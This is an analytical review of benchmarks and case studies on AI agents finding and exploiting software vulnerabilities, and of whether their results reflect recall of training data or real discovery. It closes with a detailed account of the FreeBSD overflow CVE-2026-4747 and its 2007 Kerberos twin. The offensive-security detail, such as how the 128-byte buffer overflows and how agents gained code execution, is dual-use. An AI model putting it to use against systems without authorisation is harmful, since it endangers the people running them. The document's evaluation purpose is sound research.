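Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, tested the same skill on a much larger scale, with 898 tasks built from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine inside Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives a short description and an input that triggers the flaw, but by default it doesn't see the patch. It has two hours to gain control of the program and fetch a secret, called the flag. In the main runs, Wang and colleagues switched off the standard defences that make exploits harder to write.

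An agent can fetch the flag through a flaw other than the one it was given. Wang and colleagues therefore had a second AI system read the log of every successful run and decide whether the agent had used the intended flaw.

| Model | Flags by any route | Through the intended flaw | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
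| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |

Wang and colleagues read some of the logs to see what had happened in these extra cases. Usually, while studying the given flaw, the agent had found a neighbouring one that was easier to exploit. More rarely, it had judged the given flaw useless and searched elsewhere in the program, sometimes by reading the code and in a few cases by feeding the program many unusual inputs. They conclude that agents can find and exploit flaws without prior knowledge of them.

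The logs are decent evidence for the finding but rather poor evidence that the agent lacked prior knowledge. All the tasks use old software versions, in which maintainers have since fixed and published many other flaws. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may already know about some of these, which is one reason they give for preferring the stricter count. They also instructed the judging system to reject exploits that reproduce a known public one, so some of Mythos Preview's 69 could in principle be copies. They don't say how many runs, if any, it rejected for that reason.

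Two of the researchers labelled 58 runs by hand for whether the exploit used the intended flaw. One version of the judge agreed with them on all 58 runs and the other on 56. This is only weak evidence of how well either version spots a copied exploit, because the labels didn't cover copying. The less accurate version, which was the only one used for Mythos Preview, twice accepted an exploit that relied on a different flaw, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

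In the 69 cases, the model didn't get its answer from the flaw description in the task. It could have found the other flaw by analysis or recalled it, and the count can't separate the two. Someone would have to identify each flaw and look up when, if ever, it became public. If I had to guess, I'd say recall is more likely in these cases than in the 157, because an agent that is free to use any flaw can pick the one it recalls best.

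The problem also affects some of the 157. Some of the kernel flaws come from kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays people for exploits, and these all have a public exploit and a detailed write-up. Others come from syzbot, an automatic testing service that supplies only a program to trigger the flaw. Wang and colleagues argue that contamination matters less because complete solutions don't exist for most tasks. That is fair for the syzbot flaws but not for the kernelCTF ones, and they don't report how many of the kernel successes (12 for Mythos Preview, 22 for GPT-5.5) came from each source.

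One of their cases avoids the difficulty. GPT-5.4 received a five-line program that triggered a flaw in V8, which an automatic tool had reported in October 2025, after the model's cutoff. On the normal version of V8, the program caused only a harmless error message. The agent found the cause of the error, then used the flaw to corrupt memory and eventually run its own code. It probably didn't find the answer online, because the agents' network access was limited to package downloads and build tools. However, GPT-5.4 could no longer exploit the flaw when Wang and colleagues turned the standard defences back on.

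### ExploitBench and its precautions against memory

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, kept the defences on. They gave nine models 41 published flaws in V8, along with the patch for each, and scored 16 steps between reaching the faulty code and running code of the attacker's choice. Unlike Xiao and colleagues, they left in any test that came with the patch. Many of these tests already trigger the flaw, so the lower steps partly measure how well a model reads the material it was given.

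Mythos Preview reached the top step on 18 flaws in the main runs and on 16 when the harness added reminders to keep going. Cheng and colleagues combine the two sets of runs and report 21 out of 41, so the model reached the top step on only 13 flaws in both sets. None of the eight publicly available models reached the top step in either set, although GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when it ran in OpenAI's own harness.

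People had written about these flaws before, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each, even after the patch is out. Lee and Brumley considered memory a possible explanation, and their prompt tells the model that it has no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and must ignore whatever it thinks it knows about a CVE. This instruction can't remove anything from the weights, and a model could follow it in what it writes while still using memorized information.

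Their other precaution is a grading harness that runs each submission three times, with a different memory layout each time, and gives credit only if it works all three times. In the main runs, this rejected 429 submissions that contained fixed memory addresses. Lee and Brumley say they have proved only that their grading doesn't reward memorisation, not that none occurred.

The second half of that claim is also slightly overstated. Fixed addresses are a sign of a fragile exploit, whatever its origin, and a model can hardcode an address it found in its own experiments. A well-written public exploit finds the addresses it needs as it runs, so a model could pass all three rounds by recalling such an exploit and adapting it to the grader.

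The logs would be better evidence. Lee and Brumley report that in the reliable runs they saw agents read the patch, identify what it protected and work from that, without reproducing a known exploit. Other researchers can check this for the public models, whose logs are online, but not for Mythos Preview, which had nearly all the successes. The two accounts also differ on who ran the tests. Cheng and colleagues say Anthropic ran all the Claude models and passed the results to Lee and Brumley for verification, but Lee and Brumley say they ran every experiment themselves.

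### Copied code, known techniques and new combinations

An exploit can draw on earlier work without being a copy of it. If a model attacks Larder with the exploit that someone posted in June, after changing a few addresses, it has copied that exploit. If it writes its own program but gains control through a textbook method for buffer overflows, it has reused a technique. If it joins several textbook methods in an order that nobody has published, perhaps also using a second flaw, it has made a new combination of known methods.

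Most of the successes in these studies seem to involve known techniques, at least in part. Lee and Brumley say their agents drew on "technique-level recall", as a human researcher would. Wang and colleagues cite public write-ups for several of the methods that agents used to get past Linux and V8 defences. Carlini and colleagues call Mythos Preview's methods well understood, and claim novelty only for the flaws it found and the ways it chained them.

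The claim about new chains is harder to assess, because none of these studies measures how closely the generated exploits resemble published ones. Comparing their text would miss a copy that the model had rewritten in another programming language. It could also raise false alarms, since the flaw determines much of what an exploit must do, and people working independently may write similar programs. A fair test would need to account for how similar independent human exploits for the same flaw usually are.

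Lee, an expert, compared Mythos Preview's exploit for one V8 flaw, CVE-2023-6702, with earlier public exploits. Those worked only some of the time, while the model's worked almost every time. Lee says he had once privately discussed the plan the model used with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. According to him, the model carried it out "without any publicly available information on this specific exploit technique".

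The model's exploit took a different route from the public ones and behaved differently, which is good evidence that it didn't copy them. Lee is also well placed to know what people have published about V8. But he can't have read everything, and the model may have learned a good deal about the flaw from the existing write-ups before departing from them. Two experts had already thought of the plan but decided not to attempt it. The model seems to have reached this unpublished idea by itself and then made it work. Lee and Brumley singled the case out because it was impressive, so it gives little idea of how many of the model's other exploits were as original.

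## Tests that compare flaws from before and after a model's training

A single exploit rarely shows whether a model remembered it, but researchers can test for recall across a large collection of flaws. They score the model separately on flaws made public before and after its knowledge cutoff, then compare the scores. A model that relies on recall should do worse on the newer flaws, because it was not trained on reports of them. The first GPT-4 study used fifteen flaws, which were too few for this comparison. Researchers have since tried it on hundreds of flaws and mostly found little or no gap.

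### The date-split test and its correction

Suppose model A's training data ends in December 2024. Testers give it 100 flaws published in 2024 and 100 published in 2025, and it solves 60% of the older ones and 40% of the newer ones. (These numbers are invented.) Memory may not account for the whole 20-point gap.

The newer flaws may simply be harder, though, because people and automatic tools tend to find the easy ones first.

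A second model can help to separate the two explanations. It needs a cutoff that puts both groups of flaws on the same side. Suppose model B's training data ends in December 2023, so that B can't remember flaws from either year. B solves 45% of the 2024 flaws and 30% of the 2025 flaws. Memory can't explain B's gap of 15 points, so it serves as an estimate of how much harder the newer flaws are. Subtracting it from A's gap gives the corrected figure:

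(A_old − A_new) − (B_old − B_new) = (60 − 40) − (45 − 30) = 5 points

Recall can explain at most 5 of A's 20 points. The correction can also reveal recall that the raw gap doesn't show. If A solves 50% of both groups, but B solves 30% of the older flaws and 40% of the newer ones, then the newer flaws are easier, and A's gap rises from zero to 10 points after correction.

Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which can't hold if B is much weaker than A. If a model solves only 3% of the older flaws, its score can't fall by 15 points on the newer ones. B should therefore be about as skilled as A, but such a model is hard to find because models with earlier cutoffs are usually weaker. A later model trained on data from both years can also serve as B, although it may remember the older flaws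 better because people have had longer to write about them.

The method also needs a lot of flaws. It combines four scores, each with its own random error. With 100 flaws in each group, scores near 50% and independent errors, the corrected gap has a standard error of about 10 points. The 5 points in the example could easily be chance, and testers would usually miss even a true effect of 15. (The two models attempt the same flaws, which reduces the error somewhat.)

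Mistakes about dates tend to shrink the measured gap. If a quarter of a model's "new" flaws were actually in its training data, a true memory advantage of 20 points would show up as 15. A finding of no gap is weaker evidence against recall when the cutoff is vague, or when fixes were public long before the dates the testers used.

### CWE-Trace and scores near chance

*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) tests language models on Linux kernel vulnerabilities split by date. Its test set, CWE-Trace, covers 417 CVEs and 74 types of weakness. It includes the vulnerable and fixed versions of the code for each CVE, for a total of 834 samples, with 628 from CVEs up to 2024 and 206 from 2025 CVEs. In the main task, the model classifies each sample as vulnerable or not, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

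Eight unmodified models averaged 44.3% on the older samples and 44.7% on the newer ones. Both averages are below 50% partly because two of the models often declined to answer, which counted as an error. The best of the eight, CodeLlama, averaged 52.1% over the two periods.

Most of the scores near 50% came from models that gave nearly the same answer every time. GPT-4.1-mini correctly labeled 93.6% of the older patched samples safe but flagged only 5.7% of the vulnerable ones. In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96.1% of the vulnerable samples but labeled only 4.5% of the patched ones safe. Both models showed the same pattern on the 2025 samples.

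A model that labels everything safe will get half of such a test right in any year. It shows no gap between old and new flaws because its answers don't depend on anything it learned about either. The date-split test can detect recall only if recall could raise the model's score, and most of these models used little knowledge of any kind.

The dividing line is also in the wrong place for some of the models. Zibaeirad and Vieira split the flaws at the end of 2024 for all eight models, but they put CodeLlama's cutoff at about September 2022. The test therefore counts flaws from 2023 and 2024 as old, though they were new to CodeLlama. They put Qwen3-4B's cutoff at around early 2025, inferred partly from its release date, so it may have trained on some of the 2025 flaws. A flaw with a 2025 CVE may also have been fixed in the public kernel code in 2024. All of these problems would tend to hide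 a memory effect.

A second task shows how much the two groups can differ in difficulty. The model ranks the possible weakness types, and its score depends on how high it places the right one. GPT-4.1-mini scored 5.8% on the older flaws and 27.6% on the newer ones. Zibaeirad and Vieira attribute much of this difference to the number of types in each group, 74 for the older flaws and 19 for the newer.

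### Flaws the models had trained on

Zibaeirad and Vieira also conclude that contamination gives no measurable advantage. They base this on a different experiment, in which they gave three models further training (fine-tuning) on five public collections of vulnerable code, producing 15 variants. About 60% of the older CVEs in CWE-Trace appear in at least one of the collections, so they could compare flaws that were in a variant's fine-tuning data with flaws that weren't.

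One variant of Qwen3-4B gained 33.2 points on the CVEs it had seen and 36.0 on those it had not. Most of both gains came from answering more often, because the original model had declined to answer for almost two thirds of the older samples. The variants of the other two models mostly got worse. None of the three families did consistently better on seen CVEs.

However, a model can train on functions labeled with a CVE without seeing the flaw itself, because the collections attach the CVE's number to every function that the fix changed, including harmless ones. Zibaeirad and Vieira checked eight overlapping CVEs in one collection, LineVul, and found that the training portion lacked the vulnerable function in every case. They estimate that 84% of the overlapping samples gave the model nothing useful to remember, but their counts support at most 49%. Of the 281 overlapping samples, 88 had the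 wrong weakness type and 49 came from LineVul, so at most 137 belong to either group.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about these collections than about memory. It shows that a matching CVE number is a poor sign that a model has seen the answer, so the CVE being "in the training data" is weak grounds for dismissing a result. It doesn't measure how much a model would gain from a clear write-up of the right function, of the kind a typical advisory or blog post offers.

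### Correct verdicts with faulty explanations

Equally high scores on flaws from before and after a model's training wouldn't prove that the model understood them, because a surface shortcut may work just as well on flaws from any year. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) gives an example from the Juliet Test Suite, a widely used set of more than 80,000 artificial test cases. Its file names include the type of flaw, so a model can name the type without reading any code.

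Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, checked the explanations models gave for their verdicts. They used 64 pairs of functions, each with a use-after-free error in one version and a fix in the other. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judged every function, and two security experts reviewed the answers. The models correctly judged whether a function was vulnerable 46% to 60% of the time but named the correct type of flaw in only 3% to 16% of cases. About 60% of their correct verdicts came with claims that were false or that the experts couldn't verify.

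Some of these claims came from memory. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a CVE or a known fix, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three models did this in at most 2% of answers. In one case, Sonnet 5 flagged both versions of a Linux function and cited CVE-2019-6974. Hu and colleagues count the citation as a mistake because that CVE is a reference-counting error, not a use-after-free. I think they may be too strict, since miscounted references are a common cause of use-after-free errors. The model may have remembered the right CVE but wrongly applied it to the fixed code too.

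Hu and colleagues then built an automatic auditor, VERA, to check explanations on a larger scale. The model fills in a structured record of where the code allocates, frees and uses memory, and on which paths through the function. VERA then checks the record for contradictions with the code. Across six models, the records behind correct verdicts were as faulty as those behind wrong ones. In both groups, for example, 39% contained an error about the state of the memory. In about a third of 777 pairs, a model's records for the vulnerable and patched versions failed exactly the same checks, so the verdicts in those pairs probably weren't based on the flaw.

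VERA's findings are limited because a model may analyse code well but fill in a form badly, and its written explanation may not be how it reached its verdict. The models also saw only extracts of code and couldn't run anything. It is harder to make a program crash by luck than to guess a correct yes or no.

### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the predecessor of ExploitGym, collects 1,507 memory-safety flaws in 188 open-source projects. All of them come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs large numbers of random inputs to make them fail. The flaws became public between January 2017 and April 2025. In the main task, the agent gets the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

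Wang and colleagues split the results at each model's own cutoff. The last column of the table, calculated from their numbers, shows how many newer flaws each model would have solved if it had matched its success rate on older ones.

| Model | Older flaws solved | Newer flaws solved | Expected newer successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 10.5 |
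| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 13.8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 8.8 |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 3.4 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has a limited effect. Three of the models did almost as well on newer flaws as on older ones. GPT-4.1 solved eight newer flaws, where we would expect about 14. That could be chance, but the data also fit a true gap of up to about eight percentage points, which would account for most of its 9.7% success rate. Although the benchmark is large, the comparison depends on a few successes on newer flaws.

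The same shortage hinders the correction. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini have the same training cutoff, so neither can serve as model B for the other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a later cutoff, and 54 flaws fall between its cutoff and GPT-4.1's. Claude may have trained on those 54, but GPT-4.1 should not have, and neither should have seen the 88 after them. The correction requires this arrangement, but at success rates near 10% each model would solve only about five of the 54.

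GPT-4.1 also tried all the flaws without the descriptions. It reproduced 3.5% of the whole set and the same share of the newer flaws (five of 142), so the gap seen with the descriptions disappeared. This could happen if the descriptions had helped it recall older flaws, though I wouldn't read much into five successes. The five are more interesting because, if the cutoff is right, GPT-4.1 found flaws that were neither in its training data nor described to it, and wrote inputs that triggered them.

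Among the 2025 models tested in the paper, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored highest, at 22.0% on a subset of 300 flaws. The developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have since adopted CyberGym in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. The date-split comparison won't work on the original set for later models with training cutoffs after April 2025, because the set contains no newer flaws. If those models score higher, some of the increase could come from exposure to the flaws during training, and the benchmark alone can't show how much.

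### The new flaws from CyberGym

Agents sometimes produced an input that also crashed the fixed version of a program. Wang and colleagues found 759 such inputs, and 35 of them still crashed the latest version. After removing duplicates and tracing the causes by hand, they found nine flaws that nobody had reported before. These had been in the programs for an average of at least 969 days.

The researchers then searched deliberately for new flaws by running GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects, with no description of any flaw. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which led to seven confirmed new flaws, and GPT-5 caused 56, which led to 22. Four flaws appeared in both sets, so the search added 25 to the earlier nine, for a total of 34. By the time of the paper, maintainers had fixed ten, and four had received CVE numbers.

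No published record of these 34 flaws existed for the agents to recall, at least in the programs where they found them, so the flaws are stronger evidence of discovery than any gap between old and new scores. They don't show that the older successes involved no recall.

The agents also found 18 incomplete patches, which left part of the original error in place. (The paper's introduction gives 17 incomplete patches and ten accidental new flaws, but the detailed section gives 18 and nine.) These count for less as discoveries because the agent had received a description of the original flaw. Still, the maintainers believed they had fixed that flaw, and an agent that only repeated the published account would have reported it as fixed.

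### Java flaws and the choice of comparison

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) is a test of about 30,600 Java methods, the named blocks of code that make up a Java program. For each model, it labels CVEs from before the training cutoff "risky" and later ones "clean". For Claude Sonnet 4, which had a cutoff of March 2025, 59% of the test methods were risky.

Szolnoki and Antal scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.444 on the full sample and 0.480 on the clean part. GPT-4o rose from 0.488 to 0.528 and GPT-4.1-mini from 0.296 to 0.323, while DeepSeek-v3 fell from 0.302 to 0.286. Szolnoki and Antal write that all four models improved, but their table contradicts this. If memory were the main influence, removing the risky flaws should have lowered the scores.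 They suggest that the risky flaws were harder.

That may be right, and the correction could test it. The benchmark includes DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a small model with a cutoff of February 2023, which should have seen none of the flaws in this test because they all date from July 2023 or later. If it also did worse on Claude's risky flaws than on the clean ones, the risky flaws would be harder. Szolnoki and Antal report its score only for the whole test, so whether it did is unknown. The sample also had only 200 methods. If its proportions match the full test's, about 80 of those methods were clean for Claude, and perhaps 14 of them contained a flaw.

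They sort flaws by the date each CVE was published. The date of the fix would have been safer to use, and their data already connect each CVE to its fix.

A flaw from after the cutoff may still be in a project whose style, helper functions and earlier mistakes the model has already seen. Szolnoki and Antal trained a small model, UniXcoder, and found that its F1 fell from 0.446 on a random split to 0.298 when no project appeared in both training and testing. Some of this familiarity is ordinary expertise, like a maintainer's, but a model's score on new flaws in famous projects may still be higher than it would achieve on private code.

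*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) allows a comparison of flaws by documentation instead of date. It tested nine models on 346 tasks from penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. In one stage, the models listed weaknesses that might affect a target. On average, they identified 45% of the weaknesses on the experts' lists, but only 17% of those without a CVE number.

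Models that rely on published records would show such a difference. But weaknesses without a CVE, such as poor passwords and faulty settings, are harder to look up, which Yang and colleagues attribute to scattered and inconsistent documentation. Most models also overlooked well-documented flaws in the reporting program JimuReport in a scenario built around it, and instead listed flaws in its underlying framework.

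### Tests that use only newer flaws

A simpler precaution is to test models only on flaws disclosed after their cutoffs. N-Day-Bench, from a group called Winfunc Research, does this with new cases drawn every month from GitHub's public security advisories. According to the blog AI Beat, the April 2026 run accepted 47 of 1,000 advisories. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 83.9, followed by GLM-5.1 at 80.1, Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.0, Kimi K2.5 at 77.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 68.5.

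Replacing the cases every month avoids the ageing that affects CyberGym. However, a single run has no older cases for comparison, so it can reduce recall but can't measure how much recall would have helped. The organisers could measure that later by testing a newer model on both an old month's cases and a recent month's, with an earlier model as the comparison. For now, a more basic weakness is that the April run included no code without flaws, so constant false alarms would not have lowered a model's score. The benchmark's creator has promised to add a check for false alarms.

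Even a strict filter depends on the stated cutoff, which often describes only the main stage of training. Developers usually train a model further before release, and sometimes afterwards, on material that may be newer and could include a few recent advisories. This risk is greatest for flaws published just after the cutoff. It is lower for flaws published after the model's release, provided that testers use the version originally released.

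SCONE-bench applies the date filter to smart contracts. Anthropic developed it in 2025 with MATS, a research training programme, and its own fellows. The model has to find a flaw in a contract and use it to take money in a simulation on the tester's own machine. Its score is the value of what it takes. For the 2026 version, Cheng and colleagues used 12 real exploits reported after 1 January 2026. They gave each model eight attempts at every contract and counted the best one.

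Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, for a simulated total of $35 million, $15 million more than the next model. Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit truebit, and no other model exploited makina. The count of 12 out of 12 is easier to interpret than the money totals, which can mislead because one rich contract may outweigh several poor ones. At 95% confidence, the count implies a true success rate of at least 78% on contracts like these, with eight attempts at each.

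However, every contract is in the set because a real attacker had already stolen from it, so the model was always right to assume that a contract had an exploitable flaw. The result doesn't measure how often the model would report flaws in sound contracts, or how well it would do on flaws that attackers have missed.

The dates make it unlikely that Mythos Preview had read about these particular attacks. They are weaker evidence that the flaws themselves were new to it, because developers of smart contracts often copy code from one another, and some of the 12 may involve flaws inherited from older code.

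## The FreeBSD flaw that had been fixed in Kerberos in 2007

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, and written an exploit that gave a stranger full control of the machine. Nobody had reported the flaw in FreeBSD before. In 2007, the maintainers of Kerberos, a login system from MIT, had fixed almost exactly the same error in their program and published an account of it. Critics argued that Mythos Preview had simply remembered the older flaw. Publication dates can't settle this, because the FreeBSD flaw was published after the model's training data ends, but the Kerberos flaw was published long before.

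### The missing length check

The flaw, CVE-2026-4747, is in code that FreeBSD uses to share files over a network. A request can carry a signature, and FreeBSD has to reassemble part of the message before it can check the signature. The function that reassembles it reserves 128 bytes of memory, writes 32 bytes of fixed information at the start, and then copies the credential, a block of data meant to identify the sender, into the remaining 96. The sender decides how long the credential is. An earlier step rejects anything over 400 bytes, but no step checks that the credential fits into 96. An attacker can therefore write up to 304 bytes past the end of the reserved space. This is the same kind of error as the unchecked file name in Larder, the invented file server.

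The copying happens before FreeBSD checks the signature, so an attacker doesn't need an account. FreeBSD (2026) says so in one paragraph of its 26 March advisory but describes the attacker as "an authenticated user" in the next. The second description seems to be a mistake, because markj (2026) calls the attacker unauthenticated in *rpcsec_gss*, the note that accompanies the fix. The kernel is exposed only if it has loaded an optional module for Kerberos-based logins. A library for ordinary programs contains the same faulty function, but FreeBSD knew of no program in its base system that exposed it to attack.

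### Anthropic's account and its argument from zero-days

Carlini and colleagues searched FreeBSD with the harness they had used on other projects. Each agent worked in a sealed container that held the program and its source code, with a prompt that in effect asked it to find a vulnerability. To spread the search, they first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. They assigned each agent a different file, starting with the highest rated. A file that interprets raw data from the internet would get a 5, so the file with the flaw was probably searched early. A final agent reviewed each bug report and judged whether the flaw was real and important.

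Carlini and colleagues also asked the model to write exploits for FreeBSD, so that they could report the most severe flaws first. After several hours and hundreds of files, it produced a working one. They report that no person helped the model find the flaw or write the exploit after the initial request.

The container was offline, so if the agent used any knowledge of the Kerberos flaw, it must have come from the agent's weights or from a file in the container.

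Carlini and colleagues also give a general reason to test models on zero-days. If nobody knew about a flaw, they argue, the training data cannot have included a report of it, so "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine".

### The same error in Kerberos

The security company Rival Security pointed out that the FreeBSD flaw was nearly identical to CVE-2007-3999, a flaw in MIT's version of Kerberos. It also pointed out that the two programs' code had a common ancestor and that the fixes were alike. The original records support all three points. MIT (2007) describes a function that copies part of a network message into a 128-byte buffer after a check that allows up to 400 bytes.

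| | Kerberos, CVE-2007-3999 | FreeBSD, CVE-2026-4747 |
|---|---|---|
| Function | svcauth_gss_validate | svc_rpc_gss_validate |
| Reserved memory | 128 bytes, named "rpchdr" | 128 bytes, named "rpchdr" |
| Only earlier limit on length | 400 bytes | 400 bytes |
| Account needed | No | No |
| Where the code runs | Kerberos administration program, and other programs that use the library | FreeBSD kernel, and programs that use the library |
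| Versions affected | 1.4 to 1.6.2 | All supported versions in March 2026 |
| Finder | Tenable, a security company | Nicholas Carlini, using Claude |
| Remedy | Length check | Length check |

MIT's first patch, published on 4 September 2007, still allowed a 32-byte overflow. The programmers had probably checked the credential's length against the size of the whole buffer and forgotten the 32 bytes already in it. Engineers from the University of Michigan and Sun Microsystems noticed the mistake, and MIT published a corrected patch the next day.

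The similarity between the two fixes is weaker evidence of recall than it looks, because a FreeBSD developer, markj, wrote the 2026 fix, and a length check is the obvious remedy when one is missing. Carlini's emailed report to FreeBSD, which Anthropic later published in *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, suggests instead making the buffer large enough for the longest credential that the earlier step allows. If the model had been reproducing MIT's patch, we would expect the report to suggest MIT's remedy. But this counts only slightly against recall, because Carlini says he wrote the report himself, so the suggestion may be his.

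### How the error reached FreeBSD

*Add an implementation of the RPCSEC_GSS authentication protocol for RPC*, the note on the change that introduced FreeBSD's library, describes the code as based on "an old implementation from the University of Michigan", with many changes and fixes. According to FreeBSD's log, Doug Rabson made the change on 6 August 2008, eleven months after MIT's fix. On 3 November, in *svn commit*, Rabson (2008) announced the change that brought this type of login into the kernel and added the file with the flaw. He wrote that he had tested the code extensively and believed it was stable. Ordinary use would probably not have revealed the error, since a normal credential fits into 96 bytes.

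The records are less explicit about where the Kerberos code came from. MIT says only that releases before 1.4 didn't contain it, though one of the engineers it thanks for correcting the patch was from Michigan. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a critique on a security blog, traces both versions to code that Michigan wrote in 2000. The two functions also look related, because their buffers have the same size and name. The network protocol dictates neither, though it does dictate most of what the functions write into the buffer.

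FreeBSD and Kerberos apparently both got the flaw from Michigan, so FreeBSD didn't copy it from Kerberos. The error was already public when FreeBSD added it to its code.

The 2007 warning could easily have missed FreeBSD. MIT warned other projects that used its library, but FreeBSD didn't have its version of the code yet. Rabson started that version later, from an old copy that evidently lacked the check. The fix did reach some related code that was already in use. Ubuntu's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) lists repairs to librpcsecgss, a separate package, under the same CVE number as Kerberos.

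The flaw has since passed to at least one more system, MidnightBSD, which is derived from FreeBSD. *MNBSD-2026-12* (2026) covers it under the same CVE number as FreeBSD.

FreeBSD's flaw received a new CVE number, so its entry doesn't point to the Kerberos flaw. Carlini traced the error back only to the change of November 2008, though he did mention the copy in the library. The note on that copy's first version names Michigan. In his report, which Anthropic reproduces, he told FreeBSD that he was about 99% sure of the flaw but uneasy, because such a simple old overflow felt like "something that would have been caught". Tenable had already found it in the Kerberos version of the function.

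### What remains of the argument from zero-days

The argument wrongly assumes that because nobody had reported this flaw in FreeBSD, the training data contained no report of it. MIT's advisory gives the buffer's size, the inadequate limit, the consequence and the corrected code. It had been public for more than 18 years when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. MIT also rated the flaw's severity at 10 out of 10, so people had good reason to copy and discuss the advisory. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that its training data included any of this, but it very probably did. A model that retained the advisory would only have needed to notice that FreeBSD had the same function without the check.

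Stone's review of the 2020 zero-days showed that closely related flaws like these are fairly common. Finding a flaw that is new to one program therefore doesn't rule out recall, unless someone has also looked for the same flaw in related programs.

Taken literally, the argument holds. No earlier record identified the flaw in FreeBSD, so if the model found it by analysing the code, it counts as a discovery in the sense used here. But Carlini and colleagues use the argument to rule out memory, and an advisory about another program could still reveal the flaw if it contains enough information.

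The counterexample also weakens the general rule more than it weakens Carlini and colleagues' other findings. They discuss FreeBSD in the part of their post about exploiting flaws, while their main examples of finding flaws are in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and a program that runs virtual machines. The Kerberos advisory does not cover any of these, so each needs its own check.

### Did the model retrieve it?

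flyingpenguin goes further than refuting the argument. The blog says that the model's training data contains the 2007 fix and that its discovery was "just retrieval". The first claim is likely to be true. The second doesn't follow from it, because having seen an advisory is not the same as relying on it. flyingpenguin offers no test of the model's memory and no output that resembles MIT's advisory.

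Another of the blog's arguments points the other way. flyingpenguin says that finding this flaw was nothing special, because small, cheap models can detect it too. If that is right, Mythos Preview hardly needed to remember anything. (The small models may have trained on the 2007 advisory as well, so their success doesn't rule out memory either.)

The error is simple enough to find by reading the code, and programmers learn to look for this kind of mistake. An agent would have to see that the buffer holds 128 bytes, that 32 are already in use, and that the length of the copy comes from the message. It would then look for a limit on that length and find one of 400 bytes in another file.

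Carlini and colleagues suggest that a flaw can survive because nobody looks at it closely, which may explain how such an obvious error lasted 17 years. They think a model's main advantage is that it can search nearly every important file, including those that people skip because they assume someone has already checked them.

Finding the FreeBSD flaw is weaker evidence of memory if the flaw is easy to find without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with a memory of the Kerberos flaw would always find FreeBSD's, and that a model without one would find it in 80% of searches. A successful search then raises the odds that the model had the memory by a factor of only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. If a model without the memory would succeed in only 5% of searches, the factor is 1 / 0.05 = 20, and success is strong evidence of memory.

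Carlini and colleagues don't report how many agents examined the faulty file or how many of those missed the error, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the real factor. It is probably closer to 1.25 than to 20, because Mythos Preview is a strong model and the error is simple.

The model may also have used both memory and analysis. A model that has seen the corrected function many times might flag the uncorrected one, even if it couldn't name the Kerberos flaw. It would still have to establish that FreeBSD has no check elsewhere and that an outsider can reach the code. Carlini's report covers both points with details specific to FreeBSD.

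### Evidence that would decide the question

The best evidence would be the log of the agent that found the flaw. Anthropic has published Carlini's report and a timeline, but not this log. If the agent mentioned Kerberos or CVE-2007-3999 before tracing the credential's length through the code, recall would be the natural explanation. If it started from the 128-byte buffer and then looked for a limit on the copy, that would suggest analysis, although a model can use something it remembers without mentioning it.

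The agent probably didn't mention the older Kerberos flaw in the findings Carlini read. He worried that someone should have caught the error, and he would hardly have worried about that if the agent had told him that someone had already caught it in Kerberos.

Anthropic could also ask the model, without giving it source code or tools, what was wrong with the Kerberos function and how MIT fixed it. If the answer included obscure details, such as the 32-byte mistake in the first patch, that would show the model had retained much of the record. A wrong answer would be harder to interpret, because the code might trigger recall that a question doesn't.

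Testers could check whether the model relies on such a memory by disguising the FreeBSD function, changing its names, sizes and layout. They could do the same to equally simple overflows that don't resemble any published flaw. If the disguise lowered the model's success much more on the FreeBSD function than on the others, recall would be the likely reason.

Another option is to give the model a repaired function whose new check allows, say, 16 bytes too many. A model that does the arithmetic should flag the error, while one that relies on memory might accept the faulty repair because it looks like MIT's. Such a model might also flag a correct repair, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with the Linux function in the study by Hu and colleagues.

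A list of the files in the agent's container would also help, but the post doesn't give one. If the container included Kerberos code with the fix, the agent could have compared the two functions without relying on recall.

Neither the post nor the disclosure record includes any of this evidence. For now, the model seems more likely to have found the flaw by analysis than by recall, mainly because the error is so simple, but what Anthropic has released isn't enough to confirm this.

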